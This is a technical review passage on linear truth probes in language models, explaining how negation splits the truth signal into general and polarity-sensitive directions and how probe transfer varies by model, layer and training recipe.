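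With affirmative statements only, one component explained about 60% of the variance, and the later ones explained much less. Adding negated statements raised the number of important components to two. The number stayed at two when Bürger and colleagues added more kinds of sentence, including statements with "and" or "or". They also included German translations of the first 50 statements in each dataset and of their negations, which a native speaker had checked.

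### Checking the sign rule

The order of the components gives a rough check of the derivation. In LLaMA3-8B at layer 12, t_G corresponds to the component that explains more variance, so it should be at least about as long as t_P. A probe trained on affirmative statements should then do somewhere between guessing and success on negated ones, and not reverse. The plots in *Truth is Universal* show true and false negated statements overlapping along the direction from affirmative statements. This is much closer to guessing than to reversal, so the two signals roughly cancel in the paper's main example.

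For a reversal, t_P has to dominate. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, where their affirmative probes reversed on negated statements, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about a third. Since the variance along each direction grows with the square of its length, these shares can stand in for the two squares in the formula, and the difference is clearly negative at layer 7 and near zero at layer 12. (The balance shifts again in later layers.)

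*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports the angle and the scores for the same model, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-1.5B. The experiment used each fact in four forms, like the Paris statements above, and tested on facts left out of the fit.

| Measurement | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Cosine between the affirmative and the negated truth direction | −0.415 |
| Affirmative direction, AUROC on affirmative statements | 0.981 |
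| Affirmative direction, AUROC on negated statements | 0.079 |
| t_G, AUROC on negated statements | 0.954 |

The cosine corresponds to an angle of about 115 degrees. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, t_P must be roughly one and a half times as long as t_G. This ratio almost exactly matches the bottom row of the worked example, and the probe does give reversed answers on negated statements.

A further result from the same experiments supports this reading. Vicidomini took the difference between the true and the false member of each pair, mixed affirmative and negated pairs together, and looked for the direction along which these differences were largest. The procedure had no information about which pairs were negated. The direction it found had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. According to the equation, the differences are 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative pairs and 2(t_G − t_P)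 for negated ones, so the dominant direction should be whichever vector is longer. (Vicidomini calls t_P the polarity direction, but computes it from differences between true and false statements, as here.)

This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its polarity results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. It is still a useful check because the model belongs to a family that Bürger and colleagues did not study, and because the signs of the cosine and the error agree.

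### In which models does the pattern appear?

Bürger and colleagues repeated their analysis on five more models, each at a single layer that they chose the same way as for LLaMA3-8B.

| Model | Developer | Layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct (main results) | Meta | 12 |
| LLaMA3-8B base | Meta | 12 |
| LLaMA2-13B-chat | Meta | 14 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Mistral AI | 13 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | Google | 16 |
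| Gemma-2-27B-Instruct | Google | about 20 |

They found a two-dimensional truth subspace in each model. The base version of LLaMA3-8B, which has only learned to predict text, shows the same pattern as the version trained to follow instructions, so instruction training can't have created it. In Gemma-7B, t_G did not capture truth as cleanly as in the other models, since a classifier that also used t_P could have been much more accurate than one that used t_G alone.

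Other groups have since found similar directions. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) extracted directions from the differences between the four versions of each city statement in a Llama-2 model, using a different method from the least-squares fit. It found three perpendicular directions. One separated true from false statements, one separated statements by the truth of the core proposition, and one separated affirmative from negated statements. The third direction is consistent with the two-direction equation, because Bürger and colleagues remove the average difference between affirmative and negated statements before fitting, whereas this analysis compared the two directly.

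*Social Priors* (2026), a paper on how descriptions of AI users affect models' trust and cooperation, used the least-squares fit at layer 49 as a truth probe for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The training data were 354 statements each about cities, Spanish translations, and the negations of both. The resulting t_G had an AUROC of 1.0 within affirmative statements and within negated statements. On 200 held-out statements, it scored between 0.94 and 1.00 in all 15 versions of the model the paper examined.

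### Why not one truth direction for each polarity?

One can also naturally describe the same plane using the affirmative truth direction t_A, proportional to t_G + t_P, and the negated truth direction t_N, proportional to t_G − t_P, instead of t_G and t_P. A classifier would first decide whether a statement is affirmative or negated and then apply the matching direction. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent for affirmative and negated statements, so no measurement on those statements could distinguish between them.

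Bürger and colleagues prefer t_G and t_P because of a third kind of statement, comparisons. They projected the activations for 1,980 "larger than" statements, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", and 1,980 "smaller than" statements onto the plane. True and false comparisons separated along t_G but not along t_P, as if the polarity label were 0. A classifier that had to label these sentences affirmative or negated would have no good label for them, while one that used t_G would not need the label.

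The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the model. In LLaMA-2-13B, as the previous section described, true and false statements separated in nearly opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", as they would for an affirmative set and its negation if t_P dominated. *The Geometry of Truth* shows that in LLaMA-2-70B they separate along a common direction. So the word "not" alone does not determine which sentences a model treats as opposites. The equation takes the polarity label from the sentence's grammar, and for a new kind of sentence someone has to check how the model treats it before using the equation to predict a probe's answers.

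### Limits

Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions. Other types of statement might reveal further structure, linear or not, which might differ between models. For instance, they did not test sentences with one negation inside another.

They also examined only one layer per model. Because the lengths of t_G and t_P change with depth, one direction could dominate at another layer. Poulis and colleagues, who examined every layer, regard the two-dimensional subspace as a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a general property of truth directions.

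It is also unclear whether the account holds for much larger models, because Qwen3-32B is only slightly bigger than the largest model in the original study.

Bürger and colleagues' equation describes where activations lie, but it doesn't show whether the model uses t_G or t_P. Testing that would mean intervening on these directions to see whether the model's outputs change, which they leave to future work. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested probes on statements with and without negation in six base models and their post-trained versions. The probes detected truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information when asked whether the statements were true.

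## Does the reversal depend on the model and the layer?

The reversal depends on both the model and the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative statements reverses almost perfectly on negated ones in the early layers and ranks them correctly from the middle layers on. Such probes tend to transfer better in more capable models. The equation from the previous section explains the effect of depth fairly well, because the probe succeeds once t_G becomes longer than t_P. It is less helpful for explaining differences between models, because the widest comparison used only one layer in each.

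### More capable models

Bao and colleagues made that comparison by testing their affirmative probes on negated statements from the same six topics. They used the base and chat- or instruction-tuned versions of four Llama models, and later added Mistral-7B. In each model they probed the layer that most clearly separated activations for true and false statements. The table counts the topics that met their low standard for success, an AUROC above 0.5, averaged over three runs.

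| Model | Layer (base, tuned) | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 12, 13 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 13, 13 | 4 of 6 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 13 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 12, 13 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 33 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 33 | 6 of 6 |

The trend is clear, but its strength is hard to judge because an AUROC of 0.51 and one of 0.99 both count as successes. On Mistral-7B, the probes only barely transferred for scientific facts. If a probe guessed on every topic, each topic would have about an even chance of landing above 0.5, and four or more of the six would do so about a third of the time, so the counts in the middle of the table are weak evidence of transfer. Counts of zero and six are stronger evidence, since guessing would produce each only about once in 64 tries. The six failures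 in Llama-2-7B suggest that its probes leaned towards reversal, though the count doesn't measure how strongly.

Size alone does not explain the trend. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are almost the same size, but the count is zero for one and four for the other. Bao and colleagues attribute the difference to general capability, which they judge from standard benchmarks.

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the differences between the four kinds of probe were negligible, although logistic regression and mass-mean probes can in principle disagree even about the sign. Bao and colleagues conclude from the transfer results that in capable models the truth direction for affirmative statements is close to the general one, which would mean that t_P is short compared with t_G in the equation. They did not measure the two lengths.

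The design also made the test harder than it looks, because the training and test statements contain the same facts. A probe that memorised facts would have learned a high score for "The salmon is a fish" and might carry it over to the false statement "The salmon is not a fish". Memorisation of this kind pushes towards reversal, so it can't explain the success in the 70B model.

The weakest result may be partly due to the choice of layer. In Llama-2-7B, the separation between true and false statements peaked only for the Spanish translations, and the other five topics showed little separation. Bao and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents truth differently for each topic. But Azaria and Mitchell's classifier averaged 83% on unseen topics at layer 16 of the same model, so some truth signal common to the topics exists a few layers further up. Results from a single earlier layer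 don't show whether a probe trained on affirmative statements would also transfer to negated ones at layer 16.

### Layer by layer in one model

The early reversal that Poulis and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct coincides with a larger share of the truth-related variance for t_P than for t_G. If the two vectors are perpendicular, these shares also give the angle φ between the affirmative and the negated truth direction:

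cos φ = (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²).

| Layer | Share of t_P | Share of t_G | Angle φ | Expected result on negated statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 | about 126° | reversal |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | about 90° | guessing |
| 16 | falling | larger than t_P's | below 90° | success |

The angles and the last column are calculated from the equation, and they agree with the probe results at layer 7 and in the middle layers. At layer 7 the two shares add up to only about half, so much of the difference between true and false statements lies in directions that neither vector covers.

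Poulis and colleagues also compared probes from different layers. For simple facts, probes from early layers point in different directions, while those from late layers point in similar directions, with a sharp change in the middle of the network. They interpret this as the model converging on a stable truth direction. By layer 25, the truth direction explains 17% of the total variance in the activations of affirmative city statements and 14% for negated ones, so truth is about equally prominent in both.

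From these measurements, Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-direction picture describes only one stage of processing. In the early layers, the final token carries information about whether the city and the country go together, but a probe cannot yet detect the effect of "not" there. In the middle layers, the token carries both this signal and a signal for the truth of the whole sentence, so a study of those layers finds two important directions. In later layers, the signal for the truth of the whole sentence dominates. On this view, Bürger and colleagues found a two-dimensional truth subspace because they happened to examine the layers where the model passes from one signal to the other.

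The measurements support much of this, but not the strongest reading of it. Poulis and colleagues calculate the shares with Bürger and colleagues' own equation, and they find t_P at the early layers as well as at layer 12. The balance between the two directions changes with depth, so the result limits the claim that both directions matter equally everywhere, but it doesn't refute the equation. The shares are also relative, so t_P's share could fall because t_P shrinks or only because t_G grows faster. This makes little difference for a probe, since the sign depends on which vector is longer, but it matters for the claim that the model discards the earlier signal.

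Poulis and colleagues also describe the early probes as capturing "sentence polarity". This can't be literally right, because those probes were trained only on affirmative statements, and a probe can't learn a property that never varies in its training data. The early probes pick up something that correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones.

Their other three models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. In all three, probes transferred well among affirmative city statements, negated ones and pairs of statements joined by "and". Transfer across negation is therefore possible even in a model with about 2 billion parameters, at least for cities, which is another reason to doubt that size limited Llama-2-7B. But Poulis and colleagues discuss the early reversal and the variance shares only for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,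 so the layer numbers above may not apply to the other models.

### Why studies near layer 12 disagree

Several studies have tested probes at or near layer 12 of an 8B or 13B Llama model, with results that look inconsistent.

| Study | Model | Layer | Result for affirmative probes on negated statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-13B | 12 | poor transfer, with truth directions at about right angles |
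| Bürger and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 12 | true and false statements overlap |
| Bao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | AUROC above 0.5 on four of six topics |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4 to 10 | almost perfect reversal |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | middle layers onwards | good transfer |

At layer 12 of the 8B model, the difference of squares, |t_G|² − |t_P|², is close to zero, so a small change in either length can flip its sign. Suppose that t_G has length 1, that t_P is perpendicular to it, and that activations scatter along the probe's direction with a standard deviation of 0.5. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements has an AUROC of about 0.66 on negated statements if t_P has length 0.9, and about 0.34 if t_P has length 1.1. On affirmative statements its AUROC is above 0.99 in both cases. A slightly different topic,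 model version or layer could easily change the lengths by that much, leading one study to report modest transfer and another a modest reversal. A split of four topics above 0.5 and two below is about what one would expect at such a layer.

The usual way of choosing a layer doesn't avoid this problem. It picks the layer where the means of true and false statements lie furthest apart relative to the scatter. With perpendicular vectors, the squared distance between those means is 4(|t_G|² + |t_P|²) for both affirmative and negated statements. The criterion therefore depends on the sum of the two squares, while transfer depends on their difference. A layer can score highly whether t_G, t_P or both are long. If t_G gets longer with depth while t_P gets shorter, the sum may well be largest around the layer where their lengths are equal, which could be why the criterion picks layer 12 in 8B models.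 Poulis and colleagues also calculated the ratio of separation to scatter for each of their tasks and found that it peaks at different layers for different tasks, so no single layer is best for all of them.

Depth does not explain every reversal. Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layers of LLaMA 30b, where t_G should dominate if that model developed like Llama-3.1-8B, but their probes still scored only 37% to 41% on negated facts. A badly placed cut-off between "true" and "false" would not explain scores this low, because on their roughly balanced data it would pull accuracy towards 50%, not below it. Perhaps t_P stays strong to the end in that older model. Their probes were also multilayer perceptrons, to which the difference of squares does not apply, and they read the activation at the last word instead of the full stop. The choice of token can matter. In six small models, Vicidomini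 found that when sentences had no full stop, so that the final token was the answer itself, a truth direction had an average AUROC of 0.534 at the embeddings, before any layer had computed anything. The score there should be 0.5, so part of the apparent truth signal came from which word was last. Levinstein and Herrmann saw little difference between the two positions in early tests, so token position is at most a partial explanation.

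### A second dimension in a small model

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the affirmative direction reversed at layer 14 of 28, with an AUROC of 0.079 on negated statements. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the signals were already balanced at layer 12 of 32. Halfway through the layers, the direction therefore still reversed in the smaller model but had begun to transfer to negated statements in the larger one. This fits Bao and colleagues' link with capability, but the comparison covers only two models, from different developers. Vicidomini also reports no polarity results for Qwen's later layers, where t_G might become dominant too.

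The choice of layer may have made a reversal more likely. Vicidomini chose the layer by how well it separated true from false affirmative statements, and a long t_P helps that separation as much as a long t_G.

Whether a second dimension appears in this model depends on the statements used. Vicidomini took pairs of affirmative sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and looked for the main direction of the differences between their activations. Adding a second direction to the classifier did not help. The AUROC went from 0.938 to 0.931 on 45 pairs of common facts, and from 0.792 to 0.795 on 250 pairs from CounterFact, a collection of more obscure facts. A second direction mattered only when the pairs included both affirmative and negated sentences.

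The equation predicts this, since affirmative pairs all differ along t_G + t_P and only negated pairs add a second direction. A study that uses only affirmative statements can therefore find a one-dimensional truth signal in a model where negation would reverse it.

Even without negation, a single direction did not capture all the truth information in the activations. A logistic regression on the full activations beat the single direction by 0.051 on the common facts, by 0.062 on CounterFact, and by 0.203 on a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Vicidomini attributes the large gap on the mixture to truth directions that differ between kinds of fact. The extra dimensions are unrelated to polarity, because all the sentences were affirmative. The phrase "truth is multidimensional" in a paper may therefore refer to either this finding or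 the one about polarity.

The same experiments show that a layer number means little by itself. Across 14 models from six families, the layer where affirmative pairs separated best ranged from block 10 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B (36% of the way up) to block 20 of 32 in one of IBM's Granite models (63%). The paper gives polarity results for only one of the 14 models.

### Asking the model whether the statement is correct

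In most of these experiments the model processes only a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that places the statement between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They probed the final token, which in this prompt is the colon.

The prompt changed the truth direction so much that, for affirmative and negated city statements, probes trained with the question were almost at right angles to probes trained without it. When Poulis and colleagues took probes trained on bare statements and tested them on the same kind of statement inside the question, the probes lost much of their accuracy in certain layers. This happened for both affirmative and negated statements, so a probe can lose accuracy even when the statement doesn't change.

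In control experiments, replacing the colon with a full stop made almost no difference. Leaving out the word "Answer" brought the direction back close to the one for bare statements, so the question alone did not produce the shift. Replacing the question with a meaningless sentence ("Green table running bright.") or a neutral instruction to read, while keeping "Answer:", also moved the direction, though less far, and did not improve transfer between tasks. The effect apparently needs both the question and a position where an answer is due. Plausibly, the model may have to prepare its answer at this position, and "yes" is correct for both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in Australia". A direction that encodes the answer would then automatically apply to both affirmative and negated statements. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' answers, so the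 experiment does not test this explanation.

Adding a question about correctness improved transfer most clearly in probes trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52". At layer 25, without the question, such a probe had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three sets of city statements: affirmative, negated and joined by "and". With the question, the average rose to 1.0, so the probe must have ranked the negated statements almost perfectly too. For probes trained on sums with two operations, the average rose from a low value to 0.96. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared instead in probes trained on statements that count cities.

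The question had less room to improve a probe trained on affirmative facts, because by layer 25 that probe already transferred well to negated statements without it. The earlier layers, where the reversal occurs, would be a better test, but Poulis and colleagues' comparison of transfer under different prompts starts well after them, at about 60% of the model's depth. It therefore doesn't show whether asking for a verdict makes t_G overtake t_P at an earlier layer.

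### Larger models and reasoning models

Bao and colleagues expect highly capable models to end up with one consistent notion of truth, but they could not test this beyond the 70B model. Poulis and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results hold for larger models, other families, or reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

The closest evidence from a newer model is the Qwen3-32B truth probe from the previous section, which worked on both affirmative and negated statements. But its training data included both kinds of statement, so it could have worked even with a strong t_P at the same layer. We therefore can't tell from this result whether a probe trained only on affirmative statements would have reversed.

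Reasoning models add a problem that testing more layers or larger models would not solve. These models can write "Paris is in France, so the statement that it is not in France is false" before giving a verdict. A probe that succeeds on the activations at the end of that text might be responding to the word "false" a few tokens earlier rather than to the original statement. To compare them with the models above, an experimenter would have to probe the statement's final token, before the reasoning begins, at every layer.

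## What does the polarity-sensitive direction represent?

No published experiment seems to settle what t_P represents. Bürger and colleagues define it only by how its sign changes under negation. On the usual datasets, several properties of a sentence change sign in the same way, so good scores for t_P aren't evidence for one over another. What t_P represents determines which sentences without a "not" would also mislead a probe that relies on it.

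The evidence best fits the view that t_P carries information the model computes about the core proposition before it accounts for the "not". It is unclear whether this information is the truth of the core proposition or only a loose association between its parts.

### Four readings

Bürger and colleagues treat t_P as a second truth dimension and suggest that a non-linear classifier using both t_G and t_P might beat one that uses t_G alone. This interpretation is closer to a description than an explanation, since it predicts only what their equation already predicts.

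Marks and Tegmark propose that the model represents a feature such as "close association", which correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones. This hypothesis is called correlational inconsistency. It predicts that a probe improves when trained on both kinds of statement. That happened for cities, but every other interpretation of t_P predicts it too.

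t_P can also be read as the exclusive-or (XOR) of "is true" and "is negated", which holds when a statement is either true or negated but not both. Kretschmar described it this way in an online question to Bürger about *Truth is Universal*, and linked it to experiments by Samuel Marks in which models seemed to represent XORs of arbitrary features.

The remaining possibility is that t_P represents the truth of the core proposition, whose label always equals τ·*p*. All four versions of one fact show how closely these readings agree:

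| Statement | True? | Negated? | Exactly one of the two? | Core proposition true? | Closely associated? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The salmon is a fish. | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The salmon is a bird. | no | no | no | no | no |
| The salmon is not a bird. | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| The salmon is not a fish. | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last three columns are identical. Association happens to match the other two in this example, but it can differ from them in others. The XOR and the core proposition logically must match for any sentence with a single "not", so the labels of such sentences can't distinguish them.

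The two readings differ in which signal the model computes from the other. Let *c* be the truth of the core proposition, with +1 for true and −1 for false. Then *c* = τ·*p* and τ = *c*·*p*. The model could work out the truth of the sentence, τ, and combine it with the polarity, *p*, to get *c*, which would make t_P a by-product. Or it could look up *c* first and combine it with *p* to get τ, which would make t_G the derived signal. The readings therefore lead to different predictions about which signal appears in earlier layers and about the effects of interventions.

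| Reading of t_P | "Sydney is the capital of Australia" lies with | When the signal should appear | Effect of changing it during a run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second truth feature | false affirmative statements | not specified | not specified |
| Association | true affirmative statements | before "not" takes effect | depends on whether the model treats association as evidence |
| XOR of truth and negation | false affirmative statements | after truth and negation | none, if it is a by-product |
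| Truth of the core proposition | false affirmative statements | before the truth of the sentence | changes the verdict, in opposite directions with and without "not" |

No paper seems to propose that t_P represents the truth of the core proposition and then test this. Marks and Tegmark come close by listing "accurate factual recall" next to "close association" as concepts that a model might represent on the way to representing truth. The eigenvector analysis of a Llama-2 model described earlier also found a direction that sorts city statements by the truth of the core proposition, but a direction representing close association would sort those statements the same way.

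### Sydney and Canberra

Sydney is closely associated with Australia but is not its capital, so "Sydney is the capital of Australia" combines a strong association with a false core proposition. None of the salmon statements has this combination.

The difference would show up in an ordinary affirmative probe. Take the earlier example in which t_G has length 1, t_P has length 1.5 and the two are perpendicular, and suppose that Sydney and Canberra are equally associated with Australia. A mass-mean probe trained on ordinary affirmative statements would then give these average scores:

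| Statement | Score if t_P carries the core proposition's truth | Score if t_P carries association |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia. (true) | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia. (false) | −3.25 | 1.25 |
| Sydney is not the capital of Australia. (true) | −1.25 | 3.25 |
| Canberra is not the capital of Australia. (false) | 1.25 | 1.25 |

In the middle column, the probe ranks the negated pair in the wrong order, as it does with Paris. In the right-hand column, it ranks both pairs correctly but gives positive scores to both false statements, including the affirmative one. So if t_P tracks association, an affirmative probe should misclassify popular misconceptions even when they contain no negation.

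A simple test would be to collect facts whose wrong answers are as closely associated with the subject as the right ones, negate them all, and see whether the reversal still appears. The standard city data won't work for this, because its wrong countries usually have little to do with the cities.

The model must also know the facts, because a model that mistakes Sydney for the capital of Australia would produce the association pattern even if t_P represented its best guess about the core proposition. Vicidomini found that Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed only 64 of 200 prompts from CounterFact. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the main direction of the differences between true and false affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.656, compared with 0.795 on CounterFact. We would expect the lower score on TruthfulQA if the direction represented association, but it fits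 equally well with Vicidomini's explanation that the model knows this material less clearly.

### Association, probability and comparisons of numbers

A close relative of association is the probability of the text. Marks and Tegmark measured how the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with its truth:

| Topic | Affirmative | Negated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 0.85 | −0.63 |
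| Spanish–English translations | 0.95 | −0.89 |

Negation reverses how a statement's probability relates to its truth, just as it does for t_P. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns France the highest probability of any country, although France makes the sentence false. A direction that represents text probability would therefore look much like t_P.

Log probability probably isn't all that t_P represents. If log probabilities are normally distributed with equal variance among the true and the false statements, a correlation of −0.63 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.13, while t_P had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models. Probability can also differ from association. A model that has learned the capital should assign a higher probability to "Canberra" than to "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia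 is", however strongly it associates both cities with the country.

The number comparisons from earlier sections give more direct, though mixed, evidence. In LLaMA3-8B, true and false comparisons separated along t_G but not along t_P. A sentence without "not" is its own core proposition, so if t_P represented the truth of core propositions in general, the comparisons should have separated along it as statements about cities do. Association fits better, since two numbers have no special tie that could make one comparison look right and another wrong.

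In LLaMA-2-13B, however, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions. Association can't easily explain this, because it gives no reason for the two wordings to differ. A signal for "the first number is larger" would explain it, with "smaller than" working like a negated "larger than". "The first number is larger" is a kind of core proposition, but the model has to compute its truth instead of recalling it. The two results might differ simply because the models differ, or t_P in LLaMA3-8B might represent the truth of core propositions only when the model can recall it.

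The one-layer toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues memorised individual factual associations within a few training steps, and only much later learned to separate true from false statements along a line. Since associations are easier to learn than truth, a large model might well represent them too, and in earlier layers. But the toy experiment concerns the order of learning rather than the order of layers, and its two signals need not match t_P and t_G.

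### One XOR among many?

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had suggested that XORs of features might be common in neural networks. Marks thought this wildly implausible in the setting they were discussing and set out to refute it, but his results, in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, supported Shah's suggestion.

Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the city statements and their negations and "Bob:" in front of the other half, then trained linear probes on the final token at layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. A probe for the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not", a combination with no obvious use, was almost perfectly accurate, as were probes for the other XORs he tried. One of these detected the XOR of "contains not" and "is true", which has the same labels as t_P. It still worked after Marks centred the affirmative and the negated statements separately,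 as Bürger and colleagues do.

These accuracies are surprising because a linear probe can't compute an XOR from the two features alone. It can at best compute an OR, which matches the XOR in three of the four combinations, giving 75% accuracy. Higher accuracy means that the activations contain something beyond the two features. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, accuracy on the meaningless XOR did not beat 75%, so the extra signal depends on what the model learned in training.

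Such signals can be useful to a model. With features *a* and *b* coded as 0 or 1, and *x* as their XOR, "*a* and *b*" equals (*a* + *b* − *x*)/2 and "*a* or *b*" equals (*a* + *b* + *x*)/2. Any other yes/no function of the two is a weighted sum of the same kind, so later layers could read off whichever one is useful. In the comments on the post, Shah also pointed out that combining a feature with "contains not" may be exactly what a model needs to capture the effect of the "not". Another commenter suggested that the signals could be a side effect of how attention heads work. Heads that carry two features at once may carry each a little differently when the other is present, and a probe can pick up that difference.

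It is less certain how common these XORs are. One commenter on the post tried to replicate the result in a different model, using "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the two features. The probes exceeded 90% accuracy on each feature but reached at most 75% on the XOR, which is the accuracy a probe would get by computing "or" instead. The commenter had low confidence in the result.

Even if models represent XORs everywhere, t_P doesn't look like an ordinary one. Marks noticed that XORs can keep any probe from generalizing. If a probe trains only on Alice's statements, truth and the XOR of truth and speaker fit the labels equally well, so the probe's direction mixes the two. As with negation, its success on Bob's statements then depends on the squared strength of truth minus the squared strength of the XOR. The probe transferred well from Alice to Bob but much less well from affirmative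 to negated statements. The XOR of truth and speaker must therefore be weak compared with truth, while the XOR of truth and negation is not.

The prominence of t_P also suggests that it is not a by-product of sentence truth. In Marks's data, "contains not" was visible along the first principal component and "starts with Alice" along the third, but their XOR was visible only from about the sixth on. By contrast, t_P matches the second component of the truth-related variance in LLaMA3-8B. The data were prepared differently, so these ranks are only roughly comparable. Poulis and colleagues also found that t_P dominates in early layers, and it would be odd for a by-product of sentence truth to be strong before sentence truth is. However, a linear probe might miss an early truth signal that the model stores in some other form.

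### What interventions show

Interventions could test whether the model uses the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, or whether it is only a by-product. If the model works out the truth of a sentence from the truth of its core proposition, adding t_P at an early layer should make it more likely to judge "The city of Paris is in Australia" true and "The city of Paris is not in Australia" false.

The earlier interventions by Marks and Tegmark used other directions and give only weak evidence about whether models' verdicts depend on t_P. A mass-mean direction from affirmative city statements mixes t_G and t_P, while one from affirmative and negated statements together is close to pure t_G. In both models they tested, the purer direction had more influence on verdicts about affirmative translations. If those verdicts had also depended on t_P at the layers where they intervened, the mixed direction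 should have had more influence. But t_P could have had its effect in earlier layers, and directions fitted to cities also contain features specific to cities.

The experiment that comes closest to testing the core-proposition reading uses a different task. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) studied natural language inference, where a model decides whether a claim follows from given sentences. For example, a prompt might state "John did not visit PlaceA" and give the claim "John visited PlaceA". The answer should be "unknown" if no sentence describes the same event as the claim. If one does, the answer is "true" when the sentence and the claim are both affirmative or both negated, and "false" otherwise.

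In Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct, Doan and colleagues looked for a 64-dimensional part of the activation that carries each ingredient. They replaced that part with the corresponding part from a run on another prompt and checked whether the answer changed as the rule requires. At the last token of the claim, replacing the event-match signal gave the required answer in 91% of cases in Qwen3-8B and 88% in Phi-4 Mini, even in the hardest control condition. Replacing the polarity-agreement signal did so in more than 99% of cases in both models.

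The two signals also had a joint effect. Doan and colleagues started from a prompt whose correct answer was "unknown" and inserted an event match from one prompt and a polarity relation from another. The model then gave the required "true" or "false" in 63% to 98% of cases. When they inserted only one of the two, it did so in at most 12.5%.

So models can compare content while ignoring "not", then combine the result with polarity to reach a verdict. The core-proposition reading requires models to do the same with facts in memory, using a stored fact in place of the given sentence. But the experiment did not involve stored facts or measure t_P, and its two signals don't correspond simply to t_P and t_G. In the inference task, a mismatch leads to "unknown", whereas placing Paris in Australia makes the core proposition false. Doan and colleagues also note that, when the events match, they can't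 distinguish the polarity relation from the decision between "true" and "false".

### Is t_G itself an elementary feature?

Kretschmar's main question to Bürger was about t_G, not t_P. He asked whether there is evidence that the model uses t_G as an elementary feature, or whether t_G might be a sum of other features, one of which could be the XOR of "is true" and "is French". The training statements were all English, so such a component would fit them perfectly. It would change sign on French sentences, and a probe that relied on t_G could fail on them for the same reason that probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones.

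Bürger replied that he could not rule this out, because no one can test every possible change in the data. But he noted that t_G, which he and his colleagues had learned from simple statements ending in a full stop, carried over reasonably well to new topics, new types of statement, other final tokens such as an exclamation mark, and answers in realistic role-play scenarios. He considered the role-play scenarios a particularly large change, but agreed that it would take many more tests to be confident that t_G is elementary, if elementary features exist at all.

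A classifier that relied mainly on t_G was only a few percentage points less accurate on German translations than on the English originals. This partly answers the question for language, because an XOR of truth and "is German" as strong as t_G would have reduced its accuracy to chance.

The identity τ = *c*·*p* raises the same doubt in another way. If the model first looks up whether the core proposition is true, then t_G is itself an XOR, of *c* and negation. That would not make t_G a worse truth detector, because a model can build a feature from two others and still use it to judge whether a statement is true. The risk Kretschmar described comes from properties that never vary in the training data. Only tests on new data can show whether one of these properties flips the sign of the truth signal, as "not" does.

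## Which training recipes give a probe that survives negation?

The most reliable recipe so far is to train on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, with half of each true. The method used to fit the probe makes little difference on sentences like those in the training data. It matters more on unfamiliar kinds of sentence, mainly because the cut-off between "true" and "false" often doesn't carry over.

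The equation with t_G and t_P shows why the training set should contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. If half the statements of each polarity are true, the mass-mean direction of a mixed training set is proportional to t_G + *c*·t_P, where *c* is the share of affirmative statements minus the share of negated ones. With equal numbers, *c* is zero and the t_P term disappears. The table uses the earlier example of a reversal, in which t_G has length 1 and t_P has length 1.5 and is perpendicular to t_G.

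| Negated share of the training data | *c* | Average score, true affirmative statements | Average score, true negated statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 3.25 | −1.25 |
| 3% | 0.94 | 3.1 | −1.1 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

False statements get the same scores with the opposite sign. In this example the probe reverses until about 28% of its training statements are negated, so adding a few negations barely helps. Levinstein and Herrmann's training data, with about 3% negations, would be in the second row, but the formula covers only mass-mean probes and theirs were multilayer perceptrons.

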